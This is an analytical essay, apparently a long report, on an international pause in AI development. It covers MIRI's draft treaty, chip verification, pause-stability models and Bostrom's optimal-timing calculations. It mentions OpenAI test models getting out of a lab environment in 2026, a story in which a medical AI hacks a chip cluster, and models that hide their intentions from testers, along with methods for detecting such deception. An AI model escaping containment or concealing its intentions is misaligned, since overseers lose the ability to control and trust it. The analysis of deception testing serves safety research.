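A world government could force countries to comply without intruding on private life, but Barnett expected it to intrude because he thought advanced AI would one day be cheap enough for small groups to train. Research on better methods also happens in small experiments and freely published papers. He wrote that stopping this research would take a global monitoring system and a police force to suppress what people normally regard as free speech.

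His picture of such a system comes from Nick Bostrom's essay on the "vulnerable world" hypothesis. Bostrom asked what would happen if someone invented a technology so cheap and dangerous that almost anyone could cause a catastrophe. In one scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings as they come in, and when something looks suspicious, an officer watches and decides whether to send the police.

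Barnett feared that the damage would outlast the pause. He gave the example of East Germany, where decades of communist rule still affect how people vote more than thirty years after reunification. He said he would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough. He called his conclusion uncertain because it depends on how well humanity can coordinate.

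The two parts of his forecast would come true at different times, if at all. As long as a dangerous model needs thousands of specialised chips, inspectors have to watch only data centres and factories. Mass surveillance becomes necessary once ordinary computers are enough to build such a model. On the previous section's figures, that could take from about nine years to more than a century, depending on how far governments restrict chips and research. Barnett's argument that a pause would lead to a police state is therefore strongest against a ban that limits only training runs.

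### If superintelligence would kill its builder

The defection argument assumes that the country that builds superintelligence benefits from it. A commenter on *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* objected that the AI itself might be the only winner, so the defector would lose along with everyone else. This also undermines the minimax rule, because the worst result of defecting is then extinction instead of sanctions. The author replied that defecting would then be a gamble, but that governments still could not tell whether a rival was using its computers for safety research or to get ahead.

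Fear of superintelligence and fear of getting caught can both deter a government, and less of one is enough when there is more of the other. The earlier condition for breaking a ban weighed a gain G against a loss L with probability p. To include the fear of getting caught, let S be the penalty and q the chance that other countries discover the project in time to stop it. If everyone else complies, a government has no reason to defect when:

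q × S > (1 − q) × [(1 − p) × G − p × L]

Suppose that G is 100, S is 20 and L is 1,000. To be deterred, a government that sees no danger (p = 0) must face at least an 83% chance of discovery. The required chance falls to 69% at p = 5% and about 38% at p = 8%. If p is above the earlier threshold of about 9%, the government would not want to defect even if nobody were watching.

A pause would therefore need little policing if every government were frightened of AI. But governments differ in how dangerous they think AI is, and a pause has to deter the least worried of the countries that could break it. A related point in the forum post is that the countries most likely to defect are also the most reckless, so if they succeeded, superintelligence would be built by the people least inclined to be careful.

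### Whether people would accept a police state

Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI governance researcher, replied to Barnett that a global totalitarian state was extremely unlikely and that a pause would increase the risk of one only slightly. He found it hard to imagine Western countries agreeing to the kind of surveillance Bostrom described. If people and governments ever faced that choice, he wrote, they would almost certainly prefer to end the pause.

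Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, that totalitarian states were very influential in the twentieth century, and that governments have been growing for two hundred years. He also cited Bostrom's observation that people have formed ever larger groups, from bands of hunters to nation states and international bodies. These points are reasonable evidence that a totalitarian government can arise in one country, but much weaker evidence that free countries would choose one to keep a ban on AI in place.

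However, if Stein-Perlman is right about what people would choose, very long pauses become less likely too. Suppose that after 25 years a pause can continue only under mass surveillance, and people have a 5% chance of accepting it. The chance of a police state is then only 5%, but the pause has a 95% chance of ending around that time. If the choice comes after eight years instead, most such pauses end before they delay advanced AI by ten years, so they never become indefinite in the sense used here.

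Stein-Perlman could accept this because he thought most of the benefit of pushing for a pause came from outcomes other than an indefinite pause. Someone who wants a fifty-year pause would also have to show that it could last that long without mass surveillance.

### What MIRI's draft agreement would require

MIRI's November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. The council would decide by consensus. A technical body would handle daily work, such as keeping the chip register and proposing changes to the limits, but either the United States or China could veto its actions.

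The main limits cover groups of chips and training runs, whose thresholds are given in the previous section. The draft measures chips against Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Other training above 10^22 operations | Allowed with advance notice, approved methods, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
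| Training below 10^22 operations | Free |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together or networked | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect very few private owners. The technical body could also allow larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

Each country would have 120 days to find its larger chip clusters, move them to declared sites and submit a register. It would then update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models, but they would have to switch off any chips if inspectors could not tell what they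 were doing.

Limits on research are the most intrusive part of the draft. Countries would ban work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked in these fields, track where they were employed, and place auditors in some organisations. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing diseases, would still be allowed.

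These rules confirm part of Barnett's fear, since governments would restrict what scientists may study and publish. But they are also meant to avoid the rest of it. If methods kept improving, home computers would eventually become dangerous, and the draft says monitoring them would be wrong even if governments could do it. It prefers policing a field whose leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff to watching everyone who owns a computer.

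If a country suspected a violation, it could request an inspection at short notice. The host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and no country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. To watch the other, each would have to rely on its own spies and satellites, and on whistleblowers, who would receive protection and asylum under the draft.

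Enforcement would normally begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by military force, even in countries that had never signed. They would have to stop once the threat was gone and could not annex territory. Other members would agree not to treat such an attack as an act of aggression.

The agreement would have no end date, although the draft describes conditions under which governments might lift the restrictions. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It is hard to see who would enforce this requirement against the United States or China. The draft mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but does not adopt them.

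This would come fairly close to a world government for every country except the two leading powers, which would keep their vetoes and their armies. Those two powers would decide how much computing power other countries could use freely, and they could bomb a country for breaking rules it had never accepted.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for this kind of inequality. It has 191 members and gives five nuclear powers a special status. International inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and none of this required a world government. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and built its own. A ban on superintelligence would have to work better, because according to MIRI even one violation could be fatal.

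The draft acknowledges that governments could abuse the powers it would give them over data centres and researchers. It argues that the present course is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up controlling it. This argument will persuade readers who expect one project to pull far ahead of the rest. Barnett expected ordinary regulation in every important country, so he had less reason to accept new police powers as the lesser danger.

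### How well inspectors could check compliance

*How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, assesses agreements of this kind and divides inspection into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. According to the paper, the first two are feasible today and should remain so as compute limits fall. At a monitored site, inspectors can always cut the power if other checks fail.

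They can track new chips because chip production depends on a few companies. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and only three companies make the fast memory that the chips need. A country that wanted to break the pause could not replace this supply chain quickly or in secret.

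A pause would fail first at finding undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a survey by Epoch AI, which used public sources and looked only for large sites. It located the data centres that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Intelligence agencies could presumably do much better. In its draft, MIRI expects them to find a site with 100,000 chips easily and one with 10,000 fairly easily. MIRI is unsure about 1,000 chips and thinks that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find, although the draft's own limit is 16.

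How much a hidden site matters depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, while 1,000 would take about 12 days. If a dangerous model needs 10^27 operations, the same 1,000 chips would take 32 years. Missing a site of that size is therefore a small problem at first, but it becomes serious if methods keep improving and reduce the compute needed. But if inspectors track all new chips, they only have to find the hidden ones once, and chips usually last only a few years.

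The assessment covers only technical feasibility, not legal or political obstacles. It also leaves out consumer graphics cards, Barnett's main worry about a very long pause. It therefore supports the idea that governments could verify a pause for a number of years, but provides little evidence about the later decades.

It is also hard to tell what a chip is doing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a determined state, and that AI models' abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them. MIRI's draft would therefore rely at first on inspectors with continuous access to the chips.

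Limits on research are harder to check than limits on chips, because a few people with ordinary computers could break them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that an agreement needs both kinds of limit. It notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would count as high-risk organisations and would have to stop their frontier research, but could continue to offer their existing models. But if AI systems learn to do the research, watching a few thousand people would no longer be enough.

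The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* examines five families of possible agreements. Some should be about as easy to verify as similar past deals on sensitive information or on materials with both civilian and military uses, but that finding does not extend to a halt on training. One scheme in the report would need special hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides trust to check the results without revealing secrets. Governments would have to develop and install this equipment first, and the report argues that starting now would make later agreements cheaper and less risky. IFP, an American think tank, has urged Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

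### How long two rivals could hold a pause by themselves

Verification matters only if a country that catches another cheating still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a voluntary pause between a leading country and a follower, with no authority above them. Both gain from the pause because it lowers the risk of catastrophe and saves development costs. Each also has an incentive to advance in secret, so both pay for monitoring.

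In the main example, the follower is six months behind when the pause begins. It would need twelve months to catch up in secret, because it gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's work, and this help fades as the gap closes. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so catching up takes less time. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months. A shorter catch-up time leaves less time to respond to cheating, so deterring it takes more monitoring. Once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth, so the agreement holds for 18.9 months.

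Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start. If both sides also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the pause can last 25.5 months at the original cost. All of these pauses are shorter than the five years in the *AI 2027* group's plan. A pause would be harder still to sustain between more evenly matched rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

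The exact number of months means little, because Gan chose most of the model's inputs for illustration. One of the most important inputs is the assumption that computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause. MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council cap chip production, which should slow this growth and lengthen the pause. The model also leaves out the security risk of letting a rival inspect one's facilities. But it gives good reason to think that two governments could maintain a pause for a while without a world government, and that a limit on training alone would become harder to maintain each year.

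### How a pause can be both hard to end and hard to keep

Barnett's case against a pause seems to contradict itself. He warned that governments would keep extending it, perhaps forever, but he also argued that some country would soon break it. If a country would soon break it, there may seem to be no need to worry about it lasting forever.

The voters, agencies and legislative hurdles described earlier can keep a ban in force for decades in the countries that adopted it, even while another country builds advanced AI. Germany's nuclear phase-out law lasted and its last reactors closed, but the law did not stop other countries from using nuclear power, and neighboring France kept dozens of reactors running.

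For AI, a partial ban might gain very little time. MIRI's draft estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not restrain anyone else, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. An American ban could therefore last thirty years but delay advanced AI by much less than ten, so it would not be an indefinite pause in Barnett's sense.

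A ban of this kind might not survive the arrival of advanced AI abroad. Germany could buy electricity from its neighbours after closing its nuclear plants, but a country without advanced AI might become poorer and militarily weaker within a few years, and its government would then face great pressure to repeal the ban. Repeal could also come too late, because the country that kept going would already be ahead and would have the final say over how cautiously to proceed.

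## When a pause should end, and what happens on restarting

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban superintelligence everywhere, but not forever. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that keeping humanity at its present level permanently would require draconian control over what people think and do. They would oppose doing so even without such control, because they hope later generations will explore the stars and become whatever they wish. On the other side, Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a long delay would often be bad for people alive today. He also said, in an interview quoted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, that it would be tragic if nobody ever developed advanced AI. Both sides therefore want any ban to end eventually, but they disagree about when and about what should happen first.

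### Waiting for smarter researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares would use a pause to enhance human intelligence through genetic engineering. They expect that if a ban held for several decades, this could produce people significantly more intelligent than anyone alive today, and that these people could work out how to build superintelligence safely. Because nobody could learn from a failed first attempt, Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers so good that they would never expect an engineering project to finish on time and within budget unless it would. They call this the best plan they can think of, and they like that it builds on tools that are already starting to exist.

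The plan would take decades. A child born with improved genes in 2035 would turn 25 in 2060, and if that generation was not clever enough, the next would start work around 2085. Improving adults' brains would be faster, but nobody has a proven way to make healthy adults much more intelligent. By the earlier estimate, a ban that nearly stopped AI research but left chip makers alone would hold for about 21 years. To reach 2060, governments would probably have to restrict chip makers too, so the plan fits only the strictest kind of ban.

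Genetically engineering people to be more intelligent may also not work. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects, so engineers would have to edit many of them correctly at once. Many countries also forbid editing inheritable genes, which was one of Matthew Barnett's examples of a moratorium that became indefinite. Governments might therefore have to lift that ban before they could end a pause on AI. Parents in some countries can already choose among embryos, but that only selects from the variants the parents carry.

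In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter thought that improving human intelligence was much better than building superintelligence now, since smarter people would also find ways to extend life. Another doubted that civilisation could avoid a catastrophe for the many decades this would take, because other dangerous technologies would keep advancing during a pause on AI.

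Someone would also have to decide when the researchers were smart enough for the pause to end. Governments could ask them to make public forecasts about difficult projects, such as bridges and medicines, and check the results. But even a perfect record would not prove that they could control a superintelligence, and officials would have to trust arguments they could not follow. A few of the new researchers might also find a cheap way around the ban.

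### Waiting for consensus or for proof of safety

The Statement on Superintelligence has a different exit condition, requiring both scientific consensus and public support. A government could measure consensus by surveying researchers, but it would first have to decide whose opinion counted. Researchers at AI companies know the most about frontier models and would gain the most from a restart. Excluding them would lose much of the relevant expertise, but the public might not trust a survey that included them.

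Public support is easier to measure, through a referendum or an election, but people could reasonably vote to continue a pause even if every scientist supported ending it. A commenter on Bostrom's paper pointed out that many people find biological immortality repellent. Safety research could not change their minds about that. The result would also depend on who voted. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while people who are young and comfortable would lose less by waiting.

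A regulator could instead lift the pause once developers show that their systems are safe. Bostrom thinks such a rule might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that regulators would struggle to write sensible criteria precisely enough. He also built a small model of how much testing would help. In the model, testers run a new test each time safety work cuts a system's risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk.

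Tests of this kind quickly expose a terrible system but barely distinguish between mediocre ones. Suppose a regulator thinks a system is equally likely to carry a 10% or a 20% risk of catastrophe. The system would pass a test 90% of the time if the risk is 10%, and 80% of the time if it is 20%. After one pass, the regulator should put the probability that the risk is 10% at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. Ten passes in a row would raise this only to 76%, if the risk stayed fixed. If the alternative to a 10% risk were a 95% risk, a single pass would make the regulator about 95% sure that the risk is 10%. These figures assume a system that doesn't hide its intentions.

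Another problem is that researchers can test only systems that exist. Bostrom wants a developer to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at most intellectual work) and then hold it back while people study it. A pause on training would prevent this, leaving the regulator to judge from smaller models and theory. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept that limitation because they think building the system could itself be fatal. Requiring developers to demonstrate safety therefore works better as a condition for releasing a system than for lifting a ban on building one.

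### Bostrom's model for people now alive

All three exit conditions could take decades to meet, so it matters how long it is worth waiting. Critics of AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with fatal heart disease who must decide whether, and when, to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

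In his simplest calculation, people alive today would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence would kill everyone with probability p, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%.

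The choice is more interesting if safety research makes a later launch less dangerous. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m1 the rate after a successful launch. The launch risk p falls at a rate of k per year. Waiting stops paying when:

k × p = m0 × (1 − p) − m1

The left side is how much another year of research lowers the launch risk. On the right, m0 × (1 − p) is the chance that a person dies during that year and so misses a launch that would have succeeded. Subtracting m1 is a small correction for the year people live through while waiting. Governments should keep waiting as long as the left side is larger.

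The rule follows from Appendix A of the paper, where Bostrom writes the expected remaining years of life, if the launch comes after t years, as:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 × t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − p0 × e^(−k × t)) / m1

Here p0 is the risk of launching today. The first part counts the years before the launch, and the second counts the years after it, multiplied by the chances of living to see it and of its going well. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the rule above, and solving for t gives the best waiting time:

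t = (1/k) × ln[p0 × (m0 + k) / (m0 − m1)]

Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40 and m1 at 1/1,400. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and research cuts the risk by 10% of its current level each year, so k is about 0.105. At first, waiting lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points a year, while the right side of the rule is only 1.2 points. The two sides are equal after 9.4 years, when the risk is down to about 19%. By then, about a fifth of the people alive today would have died.

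If the risk starts at 99% and falls by only 1% of its current level each year (k of about 0.01), the best wait is 35.5 years. About 59% of people now alive would have died by then, and the launch would still have a 69% chance of killing the rest. Both results match the table of waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A commenter who rebuilt the model found one mistake in that table, saying that the best wait for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year should be about 31.4 years, not the printed 14.3.

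Very slow safety progress can favour launching at once. If the risk is 50% and falls by only a thousandth of its level each year, a year of waiting lowers it to 49.95%, a gain of 0.05 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and on average half of them would have lived to benefit from an immediate launch, which had an even chance of success. The expected loss is therefore more than twenty times the gain, and waiting another year would be no better. Very fast progress also leads to short waits, because researchers soon finish most of the work. The longest waits come from a high initial risk and fairly slow progress. If the risk is 99% and research does nothing to reduce it, Bostrom's rule is never to launch.

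Overshooting the best launch date by several years loses only part of the gain from waiting. In the first example, an immediate launch gives people 700 more years on average, and a launch at the best date, after 9.4 years, gives about 910. A launch after 20 years still gives about 813, and the figure falls back to 700 after about 28 years. So even in a model that counts only people now alive, a pause long enough to count as indefinite could be better than no pause.

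### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

Bostrom then changes his assumptions about what people value. First, he discounts the future, so that each year of life counts 3% less than the year before. Next, he assumes that life after the launch would be twice as good as life now. Finally, he assumes that extra years matter less to people who already expect to live very long. Each column below includes the changes from the columns to its left.

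| Risk today and yearly fall in risk | Basic model | With discounting | With better life afterwards | With diminishing value of extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 99%, falling by 1% | 35.5 years | 97.0 years | 48.3 years | 50.1 years |

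Discounting lengthens the wait because the extra centuries of life lose most of their value, while the danger of dying soon keeps its weight. A better life after the launch shortens it. When progress is reasonably fast, as in the second row, the recommended wait barely changes. In the third row, the advice switches between launching immediately and waiting 29 years, even though nothing about AI differs between those two columns. Bostrom recommends not fixating on the specific numbers.

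Advances in ordinary medicine could also change when a pause should end. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that people expect to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then lead to no more deaths than a wait of under ten years at today's death rates. If instead AI systems just short of AGI made the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, waiting would do more harm.

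### A short pause after reaching AGI

Bostrom's preferred pause would come late. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what the dangerous system will be like. Once AGI exists, they can examine it directly and perhaps use it to help with their research. He therefore assumes that safety research will then advance very fast for weeks or months and fairly fast for about a year, before returning to its earlier pace for several years and finally becoming very slow.

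Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years after reaching AGI, and only then put it into general use. In many of the scenarios, it is better to reach AGI sooner so that the productive period of research can begin. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns against pausing too early, because people might decide that the first pause was pointless and refuse a second one when it would do more good.

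The burst of progress is an assumption, though a plausible one. It also requires a developer to keep AGI contained while people study it. OpenAI's test models got out of a lab environment in 2026, and they were presumably much less capable than the systems Bostrom has in mind. If holding AGI back is itself dangerous, it is risky to leave the research until after AGI is reached.

A late pause also needs a developer with time to spare. A leading company could pause until a competitor caught up. Bostrom likes this option because the pause would then end by itself, but he reckons that any such lead is now only a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

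### Criticism of the model

Several critics objected to what the calculation leaves out. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, pointed out that ordinary people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves, and that they also want their children to do well and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral view among several, and did not claim that it was right or that he would endorse it overall. He added that concern for children favours waiting, but people also have parents who would benefit from an earlier launch.

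Oliver Habryka thought the view too implausible to deserve such a long analysis. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments also spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but said this is very different from being indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy.

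A commenter's calculation supports Habryka on this point. Concern for future people makes many of Bostrom's short delays much longer. The commenter assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from about 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. Every waiting time in the table rises by at least four years. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, every wait is at least 28 years.

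Another objection, from a commenter, is that the simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone exactly like a plan to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years. Most people would find that plan horrifying, even though, unlike extinction, it would leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up, not that the risk is acceptable. He also thought there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing a random group differently from letting a technology advance, even if the expected numbers are the same.

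Others asked why Bostrom compared superintelligence only with ordinary ageing. Medicine might extend life without superintelligence, and some people hope that cryonics (freezing the dead so that later technology can revive them) would let today's patients wait. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer delay, but he thought that longevity research had been slow and that few people would sign up for cryonics. The model also assumes that everyone would get the new treatments. If only the very rich did, average life expectancy would hardly rise, and there would be little reason to accept a large risk.

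### Counting future generations

Bostrom reached a nearly opposite result in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. He concluded that reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point could be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because a civilisation spread across many galaxies could last for billions of years. If it lasted one billion years, a ten-million-year delay would lose 1% of its future, about as much as a one-point cut in extinction risk would gain. If it lasted longer, the cut in risk would gain more than the delay would lose.

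Barnett objected to four assumptions behind this argument, finding none of them overwhelmingly convincing. The first is that value grows in proportion to resources, so settling two galaxies is twice as good as settling one. The second is that living people are replaceable, so nothing would be lost if everyone died painlessly and an equally good civilisation took over. The third is that our descendants would build a civilisation just as valuable after the delay as before it. The fourth is that a life in the distant future matters as much as a life today.

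He argued hardest against the idea that a delay would leave the future just as valuable. People who fear AI often say that human values are so fragile that a small mistake in a machine's goals could ruin everything. But if values are that fragile, thousands of years of cultural and biological change could ruin them too. This is a good objection to waiting a million years, but it has little force against waiting thirty, since people's values have survived many thirty-year periods.

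Giving the distant future equal weight matters more in practice. If people value the future 0.1% less for each year of delay, a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth a delay of about ten years instead of ten million. At 1%, it is worth about one year.

Even someone who refuses to discount the future has to consider that humanity might be destroyed by something else while it waits. Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by Binder that weighs this background danger against the risk from superintelligence. The stopping rule then looks much like the earlier one. If h is the yearly chance that something other than AI ends civilisation for good, waiting stops paying when:

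k × p = h × (1 − p)

Individual deaths no longer matter in this case, because new generations replace the old. Suppose h is 0.1%, and the launch risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best wait is about 38 years, with a launch risk just under 1%, compared with 9.4 years and 19% for people now alive. If h is only 0.01%, the best wait is about 59 years. If h is 0.1% but the launch risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is nearly 240 years.

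These values of h are only illustrations, and the results depend on decades of steady progress in safety research, though Bostrom expects that progress to slow eventually. Still, the calculation gives people who care about future generations a good reason to want a pause of several decades, without committing them to one of ten million years. Much of the disagreement about how long to wait is about whose lives count, a moral question that better forecasts of AI would not settle.

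### The danger of never restarting

A pause might also never end. Barnett imagined a stable world government that enforced the ban for centuries, until people came to see a lack of technological progress as natural and desirable. Some other disaster might then destroy humanity before anyone built advanced AI. He did not think this particularly plausible, but he found it strange that people who fear any permanent loss of humanity's potential would campaign for a policy that might cause one.

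Bostrom describes how a pause could continue indefinitely without anyone wanting it to. A government with a launch date might keep deciding that today is too soon, just as a swimmer who has decided to go into cold water may keep waiting another minute. This could happen even if nobody is inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation has good reason to wait a few decades, and by then a new generation with the same reason has taken over.

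He thinks competition would probably prevent such endless delay, because someone else would go ahead. The danger is greater when one country dominates or when an international body has wide discretion over the date. It would also depend on how the pause began, since a pause that officials adopted for practical reasons would be easier to lift than one that grew out of a mass movement and the stigma he warned of in 2023.

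A fixed exit condition would help against this kind of procrastination. In Bostrom's basic model, the right moment to launch depends only on the current level of risk, so a government that repeats the calculation every year will find that the wait gets shorter as the risk falls. If it announced in advance that it would restart once the risk fell to, say, 5%, its successors would at least have to explain why they were still waiting. But nobody can measure the risk that precisely.

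The stopping rule can include the risk that a pause becomes permanent. Suppose each year of a pause carries a chance f of this happening, and that a permanent pause would be as bad as extinction. Then f adds to h. In the example with a best wait of 38 years, an f of 0.1% shortens the wait to 31 years, and an f of 1% shortens it to 16.

The value of f depends on how strong a ban can get. Evidence on tax havens, hidden chips and rival states suggests that a long pause is more likely to collapse than to become permanent, so a low value seems more reasonable. People also disagree about whether a permanent pause would be as bad as extinction. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Mowshowitz agrees that never building advanced AI would be tragic, but far less tragic than everyone dying. He would accept some risk of extinction to avoid it, more than 2% but far less than 50%. He also doubts that any society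 could lock in such a decision for very long.

### The jump after a restart

The size of the compute overhang, and so of the jump when a pause ends, depends on what the pause restricted.

Suppose a company spends the same amount on its largest training run before and after a five-year pause. The next table uses the same rates as the earlier calculation of how long a ban would hold. The last column multiplies the gain from chips by the gain from methods to give the increase in what researchers call effective compute.

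| During the pause | Gain from cheaper chips | Gain from better methods | Total jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and research both continue | 4 times | 243 times | 972 times |
| Research slows, chips continue | 4 times | 3.7 times | 15 times |
| Chips slow and research nearly stops | 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |

A ban on training alone would probably produce a result between those in the first two rows, since at least some research depends on large training runs. The jump would be larger if the company had also saved money or stockpiled chips. If it could afford a run ten times as expensive as before, each total in the last column would be ten times as high.

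Without a pause, the company in the first row would have made the same increase in five yearly steps of about fourfold each. Those steps are useful because a dangerous tendency may appear first in a model too weak to do much harm, which gives researchers time to fix it. Bostrom adds that without them, the world would miss the chance to learn to live with weaker systems.

A government could bring the steps back by raising the limit gradually. In the second row, developers could jump 15-fold at once. If the regulator instead lets effective compute triple every year, developers will catch up with what chips and methods allow after about five years, assuming both keep improving at the same rate as during the pause. The regulator can have each new model tested before allowing the next increase, and can stop raising the limit if one fails.

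This is much harder after a ban that restricted only training. In the first row, chips and methods together improve about fourfold every year, so a limit that rose fourfold a year would hardly reduce the backlog. Even with tenfold steps, which are themselves large enough to be worrying, catching up would take more than seven years. Restricting chips and research during a pause therefore makes the pause last longer and makes it safer to end.

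The first step needs particular care because the better methods are available from the first day. Suppose methods have improved 3.7-fold, and the regulator wants the first new model to have three times the effective compute of the last old one. It must then limit raw training compute to about a fifth less than the largest run before the pause used. Returning to the old limit would allow a 3.7-fold jump in effective compute in the second row and a 243-fold jump in the first.

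## Gradual slowdown as the expected path, and the record of 2026

Matthew Barnett thought governments would probably choose milder measures than an indefinite pause. In late 2023 he wrote that "by far the most likely scenario" was for society to adopt broad safety rules as companies released more powerful systems. He expected the rules to become stricter and wider as the systems improved and public fear grew. He thought governments would do this even if people worried about AI never campaigned for it, so he advised those people to focus on making the rules good. The slowdowns of 2026 are the first real test of this forecast.

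### Why Barnett expected rules to tighten

In 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain hosted an international summit on the subject, and leading scientists signed a statement warning of the risk of human extinction from AI. Barnett was struck that all this happened while AI had done little harm and had barely affected the economy. He thought better language models had prompted it, not campaigners.

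He expected this to continue because people plan ahead, governments often listen to experts, and nearly everyone wants to survive. He also expected AI to improve visibly over several years, which would let researchers demonstrate and study failures in weak models before companies built strong ones.

Many people who worried about AI had assumed the opposite. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for advanced AI, meaning no event after which everyone would know it was time to act. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn wrote a story about the coming decades in which a medical AI hacks a large cluster of chips, and someone uses another AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people. The public forgets these events as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, another writer on these questions, found this implausible. He said that people understand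 oil spills and do not expect each one to lead to worse, but that they would be much more frightened by a poorly understood technology that grew more powerful every year.

In his most precise forecast, Barnett gave a 60% to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Oliver Habryka had told him that he expected no testing rule good enough to catch a model that hides its intentions. Barnett suggested several methods that a rule might require, without claiming that any was foolproof. Testers could put the model in a realistic simulation, or question it after altering its weights to mimic drunkenness. They could use a second model as a lie detector, or use interpretability to look for hidden motives. They could also question many slightly different copies, hoping that one would be honest and expose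 the rest.

He worried more about bad rules than about a lack of rules. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to break the digital locks on films and music, even when copying them was legal. Some people think it also discouraged cryptography research around the world.

Barnett and his opponents could both be right. If Congress passed a good law on deception in 2034, his forecast would come true, but the law would be no use against a superintelligence that a company had built in 2030.

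### What the companies stopped

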